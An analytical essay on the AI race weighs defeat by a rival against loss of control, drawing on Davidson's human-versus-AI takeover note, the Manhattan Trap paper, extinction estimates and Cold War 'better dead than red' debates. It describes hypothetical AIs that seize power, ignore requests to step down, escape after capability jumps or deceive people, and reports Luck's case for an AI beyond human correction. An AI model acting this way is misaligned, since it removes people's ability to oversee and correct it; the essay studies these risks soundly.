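The AI might also govern people well, curing diseases and preventing wars while ignoring any request to step down. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) recalls computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, AI might decide to keep us as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he would like being kept as a pet.

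In the worst futures, people or other minds would suffer on an enormous scale. An AI might keep people alive for experiments, or run vast numbers of digital minds that could feel pain, without caring whether they did. Researchers call the danger of such futures "s-risk", short for "suffering risk".

Enmity measures how bad defeat is relative to loss of control, so anyone who is more hopeful about an escaped AI should have a higher enmity. The table shows this with invented numbers, on a scale where winning is worth 100 and extinction 0.

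| Result of losing control | Value | Pessimist's probability | Optimist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Survival without power | 40 | 20% | 40% |
| Rule by an AI that treats people well | 80 | 5% | 29% |
| Great suffering | −200 | 5% | 1% |
| Average value | | 2 | 37 |

If both people value defeat at 70, the pessimist's enmity is 30/98, or about 0.31, and the optimist's is 30/63, or about 0.48. A larger risk to avoid defeat is therefore acceptable to the optimist, whose enmity exceeds 0.39, the limit for a stable mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. For the pessimist, a 5% chance of great suffering cancels nearly all the value of the two better outcomes.

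### Why loss of control seems worse

If China won the AI race, Americans might lose a great deal but many of China's 1.4 billion people might gain, whereas nobody would gain if an AI killed everyone. This difference matters a lot to an impartial person and much less to a government that ignores its rival's gains. A Brazilian may not care very much which superpower wins, since they would be subject to a foreign power either way, but extinction would kill Brazilians too.

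The physicist Arthur Compton held an extreme version of this view. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists had worried that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Compton as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a 1959 article, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. In the simple gamble between defeat and catastrophe, that implies an enmity of 0.000003. (By 1959, though, Germany had been beaten for 14 years, so it cost Compton nothing to talk this way.)

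Loss of control also leaves no human ruler who might relent or be replaced. Even a cruel ruler needs breathable air and farmland, and probably wants some other people around. Rulers can feel pity, quarrel with their allies and die. None of this need be true of an AI. Human rule has less of an advantage if the winner uses obedient AI to make its regime permanent, but the rulers could still change their minds, while an AI that nobody could correct might have no reason to.

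The best-known argument about future generations comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if anyone survives, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. Today, 1% of the world's population would be about 83 million people, roughly the population of Germany, and their descendants could rebuild.

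Someone who counts only people now alive will weigh the differences between Parfit's wars differently. The war that kills 99% of people would cause about 8.2 billion deaths, and killing the rest would add 83 million, so for this person going from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as going from that war to extinction. They should worry more than someone who also counts future people about a race leading to nuclear war, which could be nearly as bad for people now alive as an escaped AI.

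Their view of defeat may also differ from Parfit's, depending on how long defeat lasts. Suppose tyranny removes 30% of the value of every life lived under it, and that without extinction, 100 people will live in the future for each person alive now.

| Who counts | Tyranny ends with the present generation | Tyranny is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Everyone who will ever live | 0.003 | 0.3 |

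Counting future people, as Parfit does, makes a temporary tyranny look trivial next to extinction, but it makes no difference to the comparison if the tyranny lasts forever. His argument is therefore a strong reason to prefer losing the race only if people could eventually recover from the loss.

### When human rule might be worse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A permanent tyranny fits the second part of this definition, and Bostrom's examples include both a repressive world government and a badly designed superintelligence. But two existential catastrophes need not be equally bad. A regime that wasted 60% of humanity's potential might count as one, but most people would prefer it to extinction.

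Bostrom's definition also refers to all intelligent life from Earth, not only humans. If AIs replaced humanity but had rich and happy lives, the loss of potential might be smaller than the word "extinction" suggests. Killing people would still be a grave harm to them, and most governments would presumably disregard this possibility.

A cruel enough tyranny could be worse than extinction. If a ruler kept people alive to torment them, many would rather never have been born, and on the scale where winning is worth 100 and extinction 0, their future would have a negative value. If that value were −100, enmity would be 2, and a state certain of such a defeat would prefer any chance of catastrophe. Few people expect that with certainty, and a 2% chance of it would lower the average value of a defeat otherwise worth 70 by about 3 points. Somebody who imagines trillions of tormented minds might choose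 a value of −10,000 instead. The same 2% chance would then lower the average by about 200 points, and enmity would be well above 1. But an escaped AI might also cause great suffering, so the comparison also depends on whether a human ruler or an AI is more likely to do so.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, tentatively argues that a human takeover would be worse. Davidson first compares how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and both still often go unpunished. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI throughout its training and reward it for being honest and kind. Davidson thinks present systems are nicer than most people.

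Davidson acknowledges that this comparison is too generous to AI, because an AI that has seized power is not a typical one. Its takeover suggests that its developers failed to make it safe. But he thinks they may have failed mainly to make it accept human control, and could still have given it partly decent values. People who seize power are also atypical, in that they are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which an AI with strange goals probably would not.

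Davidson also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. We know roughly how much human values vary, but an AI's values could be almost anything, so an AI that seized power might have extremely bad ones. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks such as programming, which reward getting work done more than kindness. Such an AI might fill the future with something that has almost no value to people. A human who had secured power would also have fewer practical reasons to harm anyone. When Davidson posted the note on the forum LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

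The note compares an AI with a person or small group that seizes the world, which isn't quite what happens when a rival state wins a race. The winning state's leaders may have wanted only to be safe from their enemies. If one of them used the AI to take over both countries, the comparison would fit much better. Davidson's strongest point is that sadism and revenge give reason to expect slightly more risk of deliberate cruelty from a human ruler than from an AI. But a human ruler seems much less likely to let everyone die. A state that cares mainly about survival should therefore fear the AI more, though a person who gives enormous weight to the worst suffering might not.

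### Whether a friendly AI could be a good master

Pettit's objection to kind masters applies to a friendly superintelligence too, but Luck argues that living under one might not be so bad.

The argument begins with an all-powerful God, who could also interfere in people's lives whenever he liked and whom people could not remove. If domination is always bad, nobody should want even a perfectly good God to exist. Anyone who does want this must think that some kinds of domination are acceptable.

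Luck then imagines a future in which people have grown decadent and plan to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. They destroy or enslave other intelligent life unless their AI can act against their interests, in which case it stops them. An AI that does this dominates them, but the resulting future is plainly better. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop them when it was right to do so. Parents have a similar power over their children, though Luck doesn't claim that adults are like children.

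A critic could accept all of this and still think it hardly ever justifies domination. Courts and police can stop people from committing atrocities without being beyond anyone's control. Luck's example needs an AI beyond humanity's control only because humanity as a whole has gone wrong. The argument also requires an AI that interferes for the right reasons, and Luck isn't confident that a real superintelligence would do so. People who had lost control of an AI by accident would have even less reason to expect this of it.

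Luck says that the same reasoning could apply to any sufficiently wise and benevolent agent, such as an advanced alien civilisation. So it could also make losing the race to a benevolent rival look better. But a rival government is harder to imagine in that role than an impartial AI, because it favours its own citizens and holds grudges.

According to Luck, it matters a great deal whether friendly rule is a good outcome. People board planes despite a small chance of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. They would stay at home if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived. But a state in a race can't avoid the danger by choosing not to build superintelligence, because its rival may build it anyway and put everyone at risk.

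### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the badness of defeat and the danger of losing control, treated separately so far, are connected. They ask what else follows if we grant, for the sake of argument, what people who favour racing usually assume: the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

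An AI powerful enough to defeat every other country's armed forces would also be an enormous threat to its owner if it escaped. Escape also becomes more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, and methods of control that worked before the jump may fail after it. The AI must beat the best AI systems of its owner's rivals as well as their armies, and if it improved slowly, those rivals would see the danger in time to copy it, steal it or attack its data centres.

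The argument about how bad an escape would be has a gap, because an AI strong enough to win for its owner might not be strong enough to defeat that owner. A state can give an AI it controls factories, power stations and an army, while an escaped AI might have to fight the state for them. The gap matters less for a very capable AI, which could persuade or trick people into helping it, or for one that escaped only after the army had come to depend on it.

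A reason to worry less about losing control can also be a reason to worry less about losing the race. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a post that omits hedges for readability, claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. That would be easier to believe if many people had powerful AI systems that could contain the rogue one. Those systems could also resist a hostile state's AI.

Racing can still be rational, because a decisive advantage raises a state's break-even risk as well as the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a government with an enmity of 0.2 thinks its AI has a 5% chance of escaping. Racing is worth 0.95 to it and defeat 0.8. Then it becomes convinced that superintelligence will be decisive, which raises its enmity to 0.9 and its estimate of the chance of escape to 40%. Racing is now worth 0.6 and defeat 0.1. The government has a stronger reason to race even though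 escape is eight times as likely, because the gap between racing and defeat has grown from 0.15 to 0.5.

Katzke and Futerman give a similar example themselves. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which will lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it prefers the 10% risk to the 20% risk.

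That choice depends on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe (an enmity of 1). If China's AI would certainly stay under control and the present situation is as good as winning, building is worth 0.9 and holding back is worth 1 − 0.2e, where e is enmity. The United States should then build only if its enmity is above 0.5. But if a Chinese AI had a 50% chance of escaping control, the United States would do better to build at any enmity above zero.

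Katzke and Futerman's main argument against racing is that both countries would prefer a world where neither builds superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, a coordination game that other models also produce. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read the usual way, the paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intention clear.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification could be enough to justify holding back.

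The threshold is low because a country racing alone is assumed to get a payoff of only 2, since war, loss of control or a coup would probably spoil its victory. If racing alone were worth 9, a country should hold back only if there were at least an even chance that its rival would too. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a country would do better to race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but that likelihood affects how easy it is to reach an agreement. They show that people who expect a decisive advantage should also expect a very dangerous race and want a verified agreement, but they don't show that a country should stop when it knows its rival won't.

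### If nobody can control superintelligence

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that it is smarter to rush ahead and make sure the good guys have the lead. They say that modern methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that solving such a problem would normally take a lot of trial and error, which is impossible when the first serious error kills everyone. They consider AI researchers worse prepared than the operators of Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, and whose reactor still exploded. They argue that an AI doesn't acquire good values just because good people build it, so it makes no difference who does.

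In the race models, this means the chance of catastrophe is close to 100% whoever wins. Winning instead of losing is worth (1 − r)e, where r is the chance of catastrophe and e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5 and a 10% risk, that is 45 points out of 100. At the same enmity and a 99% risk, it is half a point, so fear of the rival's values becomes almost irrelevant. Getting everybody to stop is then worth 99 points, if the present situation is as good as winning.

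The claim is a better argument for stopping everyone than for one country stopping alone. If a rival is certain to go ahead with an equally dangerous AI, one country's restraint saves nobody, though it may allow time for an agreement. The claim also depends on the risk being extremely high. Lawfare's review objects that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% has good reason to fear superintelligence, but can't use this argument to dismiss the question of who builds it.

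### What current estimates imply

In the most useful survey, from 2023, researchers asked AI experts how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). At the public event in the paper's title, held at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before anyone spoke, though people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

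Individual researchers have given higher figures in 2026. In September, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

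*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several more estimates of the chance of doom. Geoffrey Hinton gave 10 to 20% in August, lower than the 50% that Amadori and colleagues list for him. He also said that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Elon Musk has said about 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%, while Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

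*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question, and almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. Since these models learned from what people have written, their agreement is not independent evidence.

The next table applies the simplest break-even rule, which assumes that a state that races is sure to win and that its rival's AI would be safe. It uses 15% for Hinton.

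| Estimate | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' median, 2023: 5% | Race | Race | Race |
| Hinton, August 2026: 10–20% | Hold back | Race | Race |
| Irving, cited October 2026: about 50% | Hold back | Hold back | Race |
| Williams, reported September 2026: 70% | Hold back | Hold back | Race |
| Yampolskiy, reported September 2026: 99.99% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

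A government that considers defeat nearly as bad as catastrophe would race under every estimate except Yampolskiy's. A government with an enmity of 0.1 would hold back under every estimate except the survey median. Hubinger's figure is a minimum, so it implies holding back at 0.1 but doesn't determine what a government would do in the other two cases.

These estimates cover different things. Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years, while others include misuse of AI by people or a collapse of civilisation. Most also forecast the overall chance of catastrophe, whereas the rule needs the chance if the state races. If Hinton reached 15% by assuming an even chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe if somebody does would be 30%. That is still below 40%, so the middle column wouldn't change, but the gap would be much smaller.

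The rule also assumes that holding back removes the danger. If the rival would go ahead anyway, and its unhurried AI carried half the risk of a rushed one, the break-even risk would rise to 2e/(1 + e), or about 18%, 57% and 95% for the three levels of enmity. A government that accepted Hinton's figure would then race even at an enmity of 0.1, and one that accepted Irving's would race at 0.4. One that accepted Williams's 70% would still hold back at 0.4.

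## The Cold War argument over "better dead than red"

During the Cold War, people in the West also had to compare rule by a rival with a catastrophe that might end humanity. Many answered with a slogan. "Better dead than red" meant that they would rather risk nuclear war than live under communism, and "better red than dead" meant the reverse. Philosophers argued about the same choice more carefully, and some of their arguments apply to AI.

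### Where the slogans came from

"Better dead than red" is older than nuclear weapons. The earliest English example in Word Histories' *‘better red than dead’* (2018) is from 1930, when the American magazine *The Nation* mocked a factory owner who questioned job applicants about "dangerous ideas". The magazine proposed the phrase as an epitaph for workers who starved. In 1938, Nazis in Graz, Austria, chanted "better dead than red-white-red", referring to the colours of the Austrian flag. There is no evidence that the German phrase came before the English one, though people sometimes credit the anti-communist version to Joseph Goebbels. The phrase had its Cold War meaning by September 1959, when a woman used it at a Chicago rally against a visit by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

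The reverse slogan seems to have come from West Germany. In July 1958, an Ohio newspaper reported that the socialists in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had campaigned "along lines sometimes described as 'better Red than dead'", after West Germany had decided to accept tactical atomic weapons. The socialists lost, and according to the newspaper, they were hurt by the execution a month earlier of Imre Nagy, the leader of the 1956 Hungarian revolution.

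The idea is older than the slogan. In 1937, the French novelist and pacifist Jean Giono said he would rather be a living German than a dead Frenchman. Germany conquered France three years later, and most French people survived the occupation, which lasted about four years. But the choice Giono described was not open to everyone. The Germans, with help from the French police, deported about 75,000 Jews from France, and nearly all of them died.

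### Russell before and after the hydrogen bomb

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell denied inventing the slogan "better red than dead", though many people thought he had. BRACERS' *Record Detail for 30611* (2014), an entry in the catalogue of his letters, summarises one from December 1961 in which he blamed the journalists Joseph and Stewart Alsop for the story. He wrote that the real choice was between drifting into war and fighting the intolerance and apathy that caused the drift. But in 1958 he had written that if the only alternatives left were communist domination and human extinction, domination would be the lesser evil.

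In 1945 Russell had come close to saying the opposite. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) quotes him writing that October that he would prefer "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. He wanted other countries to form a confederation and give the Soviet Union time to consider joining. If it refused, he thought, they would have grounds for war. In January 1948 he argued that a war in the next year or two might be short, because only one side would have atomic bombs. Lackey thinks Russell's underlying argument was the utilitarian one that a small, one-sided atomic war soon would be less bad than an enormous two-sided one later.

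Scholars still argue about whether this amounted to calling for preventive war. Blitz (2002) says in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that it did not, because Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war only if it refused international control of atomic energy. He contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he wanted to do it today. The distinction is fair, but Russell meant the threat. Asked in a 1959 interview whether he would have used the bombs if the Soviets hadn't given way, he said he would.

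Russell also overestimated American atomic strength. The United States had 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and no more than 50 in 1948. In a 1948 practice night raid on Dayton, Ohio, not one American bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey thinks an attack would have massacred Russian civilians and left the Red Army occupying western Europe, which was close to the result Russell most wanted to avoid. The size of the arsenal was secret, and Russell had relied on "some people who knew", who told him that atomic bombs would finish the war quickly. A government that believed its lead in AI was decisive could easily be misinformed in the same way.

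Russell's ranking changed mainly because weapons became more destructive. A few atomic bombs could destroy cities but not the human species. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) says that hydrogen bombs were about a thousand times more powerful, and cites a 1958 American estimate that a war would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everybody in western Europe and Britain. Enmity falls if catastrophe becomes much worse while defeat stays about as bad. Russell's enmity could therefore fall from above 1 in 1945 to far below 1 in 1958 without him thinking any better of Soviet rule.

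### Hook and Jaspers on survival

The American philosopher Sidney Hook argued with Russell in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Hook thought that people who would do anything to stay alive would end up betraying every person and cause they cared about. He also argued, on practical grounds, that the West would probably never have to fight if it was willing to, because Soviet leaders wanted to live too. If it announced that it would sooner surrender, it could expect one demand after another.

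Hook (1962) returned to the subject in *Partisan Review*, writing that the stake in the Cold War was the freedom to say "no" to tyranny. He called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender, since the West had so far avoided both. His alternative was to keep the weapons, since the balance of terror might last until both sides agreed to disarm under proper controls. Russell also rejected the slogan's choice, but his alternative depended on getting rid of the weapons. As Blitz points out, he put his hopes in a movement for disarmament and the abolition of war.

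Hook also warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". This was plausible because communist countries could fight one another, as the Soviet Union and China did on their shared border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons. Similarly, a country could submit to the winner of an AI race, and the winner could later lose control of its AI. This is why a state's break-even risk goes up when it thinks its rival is careless.

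In 1958 the German philosopher Karl Jaspers published a book on the atom bomb, which appeared in English as *The Future of Mankind*. The bomb could end human life, and he regarded totalitarian rule as the only threat as serious, because it could end a life worth living. He did not conclude that people should choose war, and hoped that a moral change would let them avoid both dangers. But he denied that survival always comes first. If the two threats really are equal, enmity is 1.

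Jaspers had lived under totalitarian rule, staying in Heidelberg with his Jewish wife throughout the Nazi period. American troops arrived in the spring of 1945, about two weeks before the Nazis had planned to deport the couple. He lived for another 24 years and wrote much of his work on freedom in that time, so life under the Nazis had not ended his chance of a life worth living. But foreign armies rescued him, and there would have been none if the Nazis had ruled the whole world.

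### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

Governments were choosing between policies that each carried some risk of both war and subjection, never between the certainty of one and the certainty of the other. McMahan (1986) points out that the "red or dead" debate greatly oversimplifies the issue for this reason, and *Quick and the Dead*, an editorial from the early years of the disarmament movement, predicted that any nuclear war would start by accident.

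In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka analysed the choice as one between two risks. He argued that a superpower that gives up nuclear deterrence faces a larger risk of domination by its rival than the risk of nuclear war it would face by keeping deterrence, but that nuclear war would be the worse disaster. He asked which policy was better for humanity as a whole.

One existing rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Under this rule, a country should give up deterrence, because nuclear war is worse than domination. But the same would be true if the chance of war were one in a billion and domination were certain, which seems far too cautious. Another rule is to weight each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This requires reasonably good numbers, which Kavka thought nobody had. People could say which disaster was worse and which was more likely,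 but not by how much.

Kavka therefore proposed the disaster avoidance principle, which applies when someone must choose between potential disasters and can rank their probabilities and badness but can't measure either reliably. Under this principle, it is rational to choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster happening. He restricted it to cases where all the disasters are extremely bad and none is vastly worse than the others.

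Some invented numbers show how this works, though Kavka's point was that real ones weren't available.

| Policy | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of Soviet domination | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep nuclear weapons | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Give them up | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The total chance of disaster is much lower if the superpower keeps its weapons, so the principle favours keeping them. Kavka concluded that deterrence was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

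With these numbers, weighing the outcomes by probability usually gives the same answer. If war counts as a loss of 1 and domination as a loss of d, keeping the weapons has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.01d, and giving them up has an expected loss of 0.5d. Keeping them is therefore better if domination is more than about 4% as bad as war, and most people would probably agree that it is. But if war would mean extinction, future people count, and tyranny would last only a generation, the answer changes. On the illustrative figures used earlier for Parfit's argument, d would then be about 0.003, and the superpower should disarm.

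This makes Kavka's restriction very important. Choosing the lowest total chance of disaster is the same as weighing outcomes by probability and treating both disasters as equally bad, so using the principle amounts to assuming an enmity of 1. That may be a sensible way to cope with ignorance if domination is half or even a fifth as bad as war. If extinction could be hundreds of times worse than domination, as Russell's argument about later generations implies, the principle doesn't apply.

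### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who says "better dead than red" may mean that they would rather die than submit, or that their nation would. They may mean that it would be better for humanity to end than to live under communism. Or they may mean only that the West should say such things to deter an attack. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

The personal claim is the easiest to defend. Anti-communists liked to quote Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death, and Russell thought Henry was right. The American cause could not win unless some Americans died for it, so Henry's death might have helped make others free. Russell thought dying for a good cause was noble if it helped the cause, but mere fanaticism if it almost certainly wouldn't. A nuclear war could not have produced the liberty Henry wanted. Even Herman Kahn, an American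 strategist who thought such a war might be survivable, expected it to lead at best to what he called "disaster socialism".

Few people who lived under communism behaved as if they preferred certain death. About 5,000 people escaped across the Berlin Wall, and at least 140 died there. Those who tried to cross took a serious risk to get out, which most of their neighbours weren't willing to do. People who say they prefer death to subjection may mean that they would accept some risk of death to avoid it. Accepting a 5% risk implies a far lower enmity than accepting certain death.

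The claim about a nation is harder to defend, even when most of the nation agrees with it. In 1961, Gallup asked Americans whether they would rather fight an all-out nuclear war or live under communist rule, and 81% chose war while 6% chose communist rule. The Allensbach Institute asked a similar question several times during the Cold War in West Germany, which would have been one of the main battlefields. There, people who would avoid war even if it meant a communist government usually outnumbered those who wouldn't.

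The American figure probably isn't evidence of an enmity above 1. The question was about fighting a war, not about everybody dying, and many Americans may have expected to survive and win. They also risked nothing by sounding brave to an interviewer. Even if all 81% meant what they said, they would have been choosing death for the other 19% and for every American child.

Any war of self-defence puts children in danger, and most people think some of these wars are justified. So it can't always be wrong to risk the lives of people who haven't agreed to it. The risk is usually justified because most of those children will survive and grow up in a free country. That justification gets weaker as their chance of survival falls, and it disappears if the war would kill all of them.

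Some people did make the claim about humanity. In a passage from his autobiography, included in Matsushita's collection of his quotes, Bertrand Russell describes a BBC discussion with Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady. She said she would rather the human race be destroyed than succumb to communism. Russell thought he must have misheard her until he read her remarks in the next morning's newspapers.

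Russell had two good replies to this view. One was that most of the world had no part in the quarrel. A country might have the right to defend its own form of government, but not to exterminate millions of people in India and Africa who only wanted to be left alone. The same applies to the enemy's people, since a Ukrainian farmer already lived under Soviet rule and dying in an American attack would not have freed him.

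The other reply was that tyrannies end. Russell argued that even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies said, later generations could improve it, whereas nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses". Eastern Europe's history supports him. Soviet troops killed about 2,500 Hungarians while putting down the 1956 revolution, and freedom seemed unlikely for decades afterwards. Yet the communist governments of Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia all lost power in 1989. A Pole born in 1948 was then about 41 and could expect to spend decades in a democracy. North Korea is less encouraging, because the same family has ruled it since 1948.

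The remaining claim, that the West should say "better dead than red" to deter an attack, could be right even if the others are wrong. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) discusses a defender who intends to retaliate after an attack, although retaliation would be wrong. This intention looks evil, but it may prevent the attack and so harm no one. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), argues that retaliation would not be rational even on grounds of self-interest, because the country would already be in ruins. If Kenny is right, a government has good reason to threaten retaliation but would have no reason to carry it out.

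But a threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and the best way to make it believable is to prepare to carry it out. Governments must train crews to launch missiles without hesitation and keep the missiles ready at all times, which makes it possible to kill millions of people by mistake. Russell mentions that American radar operators had mistaken flocks of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles. He thought that war was unlikely in any given month but almost certain if the Cold War went on long enough. If the chance of war were 1% each year, for example, the chance of at least one war in 40 years would be about 33%. A threat that nobody wants to carry out can therefore be more dangerous than it looks, though it may still be better than having no deterrent.

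### How far the argument applies to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race could follow the logic of "better dead than red" and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems unacceptable. They write that this would amount to "global Russian roulette" if several powers did it. If two countries each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%, slightly higher than the 17% risk from one trigger pull with one bullet in a six-shooter. With three countries, the chance would be 27%.

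They would like governments to stay close to Compton's limit of three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher. In their account, Compton's colleagues could calculate the chance of igniting the atmosphere, and went ahead because the result was below his limit. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence in a similar way, so a government that adopted Compton's limit could not show that it had met it.

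Under the simple break-even rule, officials don't need to hate their rival very much to accept a double-digit risk of extinction. An official who rejects "better dead than red" as fanatical and believes extinction is ten times worse than defeat could still approve a project with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

The objection that the risk falls on people who haven't agreed to it applies fully to AI, since an escaped superintelligence may kill people in countries that took no part in the race. Hook's complaint about false choices also applies, because people who say a country must either race or submit leave out the option of a verified agreement, just as people in his day left out the balance of terror.

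Kavka's reasoning supports racing less than it supported deterrence. Suppose that a state that races has a 20% chance of causing or suffering a loss of control, and otherwise an even chance of losing to its rival. Suppose also that a rival racing alone would certainly finish, with a 10% risk of losing control, and that a rival that signs an agreement has a 10% chance of breaking it and finishing in secret.

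| Policy | Loss of control | Defeat | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Hold back alone | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Agree that both stop | 1% | 9% | 10% |

The disaster avoidance principle favours racing over holding back alone, but an agreement is much better than either. In the nuclear example, keeping the weapons reduced the total chance of disaster to 3%. Here racing leaves it at 60%, because a state that races may still lose. The principle therefore supports racing only if there is no prospect of an agreement that both sides would mostly keep.

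The biggest difference is how the danger arises. Nuclear weapons do most of their harm if fired, so a country could build them, threaten to use them and, with luck, never kill anyone. The main danger of superintelligence comes from building and running it at all. Hook could hope that courage would prevent the war he was willing to risk, but a government that hurries its AI project is already running the risk, and its courage does nothing to make the AI obedient.

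For the same reason, tough talk is less useful in an AI race. During the Cold War, a government that declared it would never submit might persuade its enemy to leave it alone. But in what Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world, each side races if it expects the other to. A government that announced it would risk anything to avoid losing would give its rival a reason to race, even if it were bluffing. A conditional threat would work better, such as threatening to sabotage the rival's data centres if it broke an agreement. That is closer to nuclear deterrence and has some of the same problems, including false alarms.

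Russell's best argument, that tyranny is temporary, is also weaker for AI. Eastern Europe became free partly because Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send in the army, but a regime with obedient machines and no rivals might last indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable.

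In other ways, loss of control is worse even than nuclear war. Russell thought fallout might stay mostly north of the equator and leave some countries in the south intact. An escaped superintelligence seeking resources would have no reason to stop at the equator. It would also harm both rivals, and it would not need to be at war with anyone to do so. Both sides therefore share an interest in preventing loss of control, unless one would rather have a catastrophe than lose.

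### When losing is worse than catastrophe

A state with that preference has an enmity above 1. Russell thought Adolf Hitler was a real example, and did not doubt that in his last days Hitler "would have preferred the end of man to the ignominy of surrender". There is some evidence for this. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, transport and supplies, though Germans would need them to survive after the war. Russell expected that if anyone invented a doomsday machine, a device that could kill everyone in the world at once, some nation of fanatics facing defeat would probably use it.

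Enmity can also rise during a confrontation. In 1959, Russell compared the Cold War to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. (Lackey searched prominent books on nuclear strategy and found no earlier use of the comparison.) Russell feared that after enough rounds, statesmen would come to feel that losing face was "more dreadful than nuclear annihilation". Their enmity would then have passed 1, although nothing about life under the enemy had changed.

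Armstrong and colleagues model what a state with such an enmity would want. If the winner's AI has probability s of working safely, a loser with enmity e gets a payoff of (1 − e)s.

| Loser's enmity | Payoff if the winner's AI is 50% safe | Payoff if it is 90% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.45 |

At an enmity of 0.4, the loser is better off if the winner is careful. At 1, it doesn't care whether the winner is careful. At 1.5, it would be better off if the winner were careless, because it would prefer the winner's AI to fail and kill everyone. Such a state would keep quiet about any dangerous flaw it found in its rival's system, and it might also try to sabotage the rival's safety measures while leaving the rest of the project alone.

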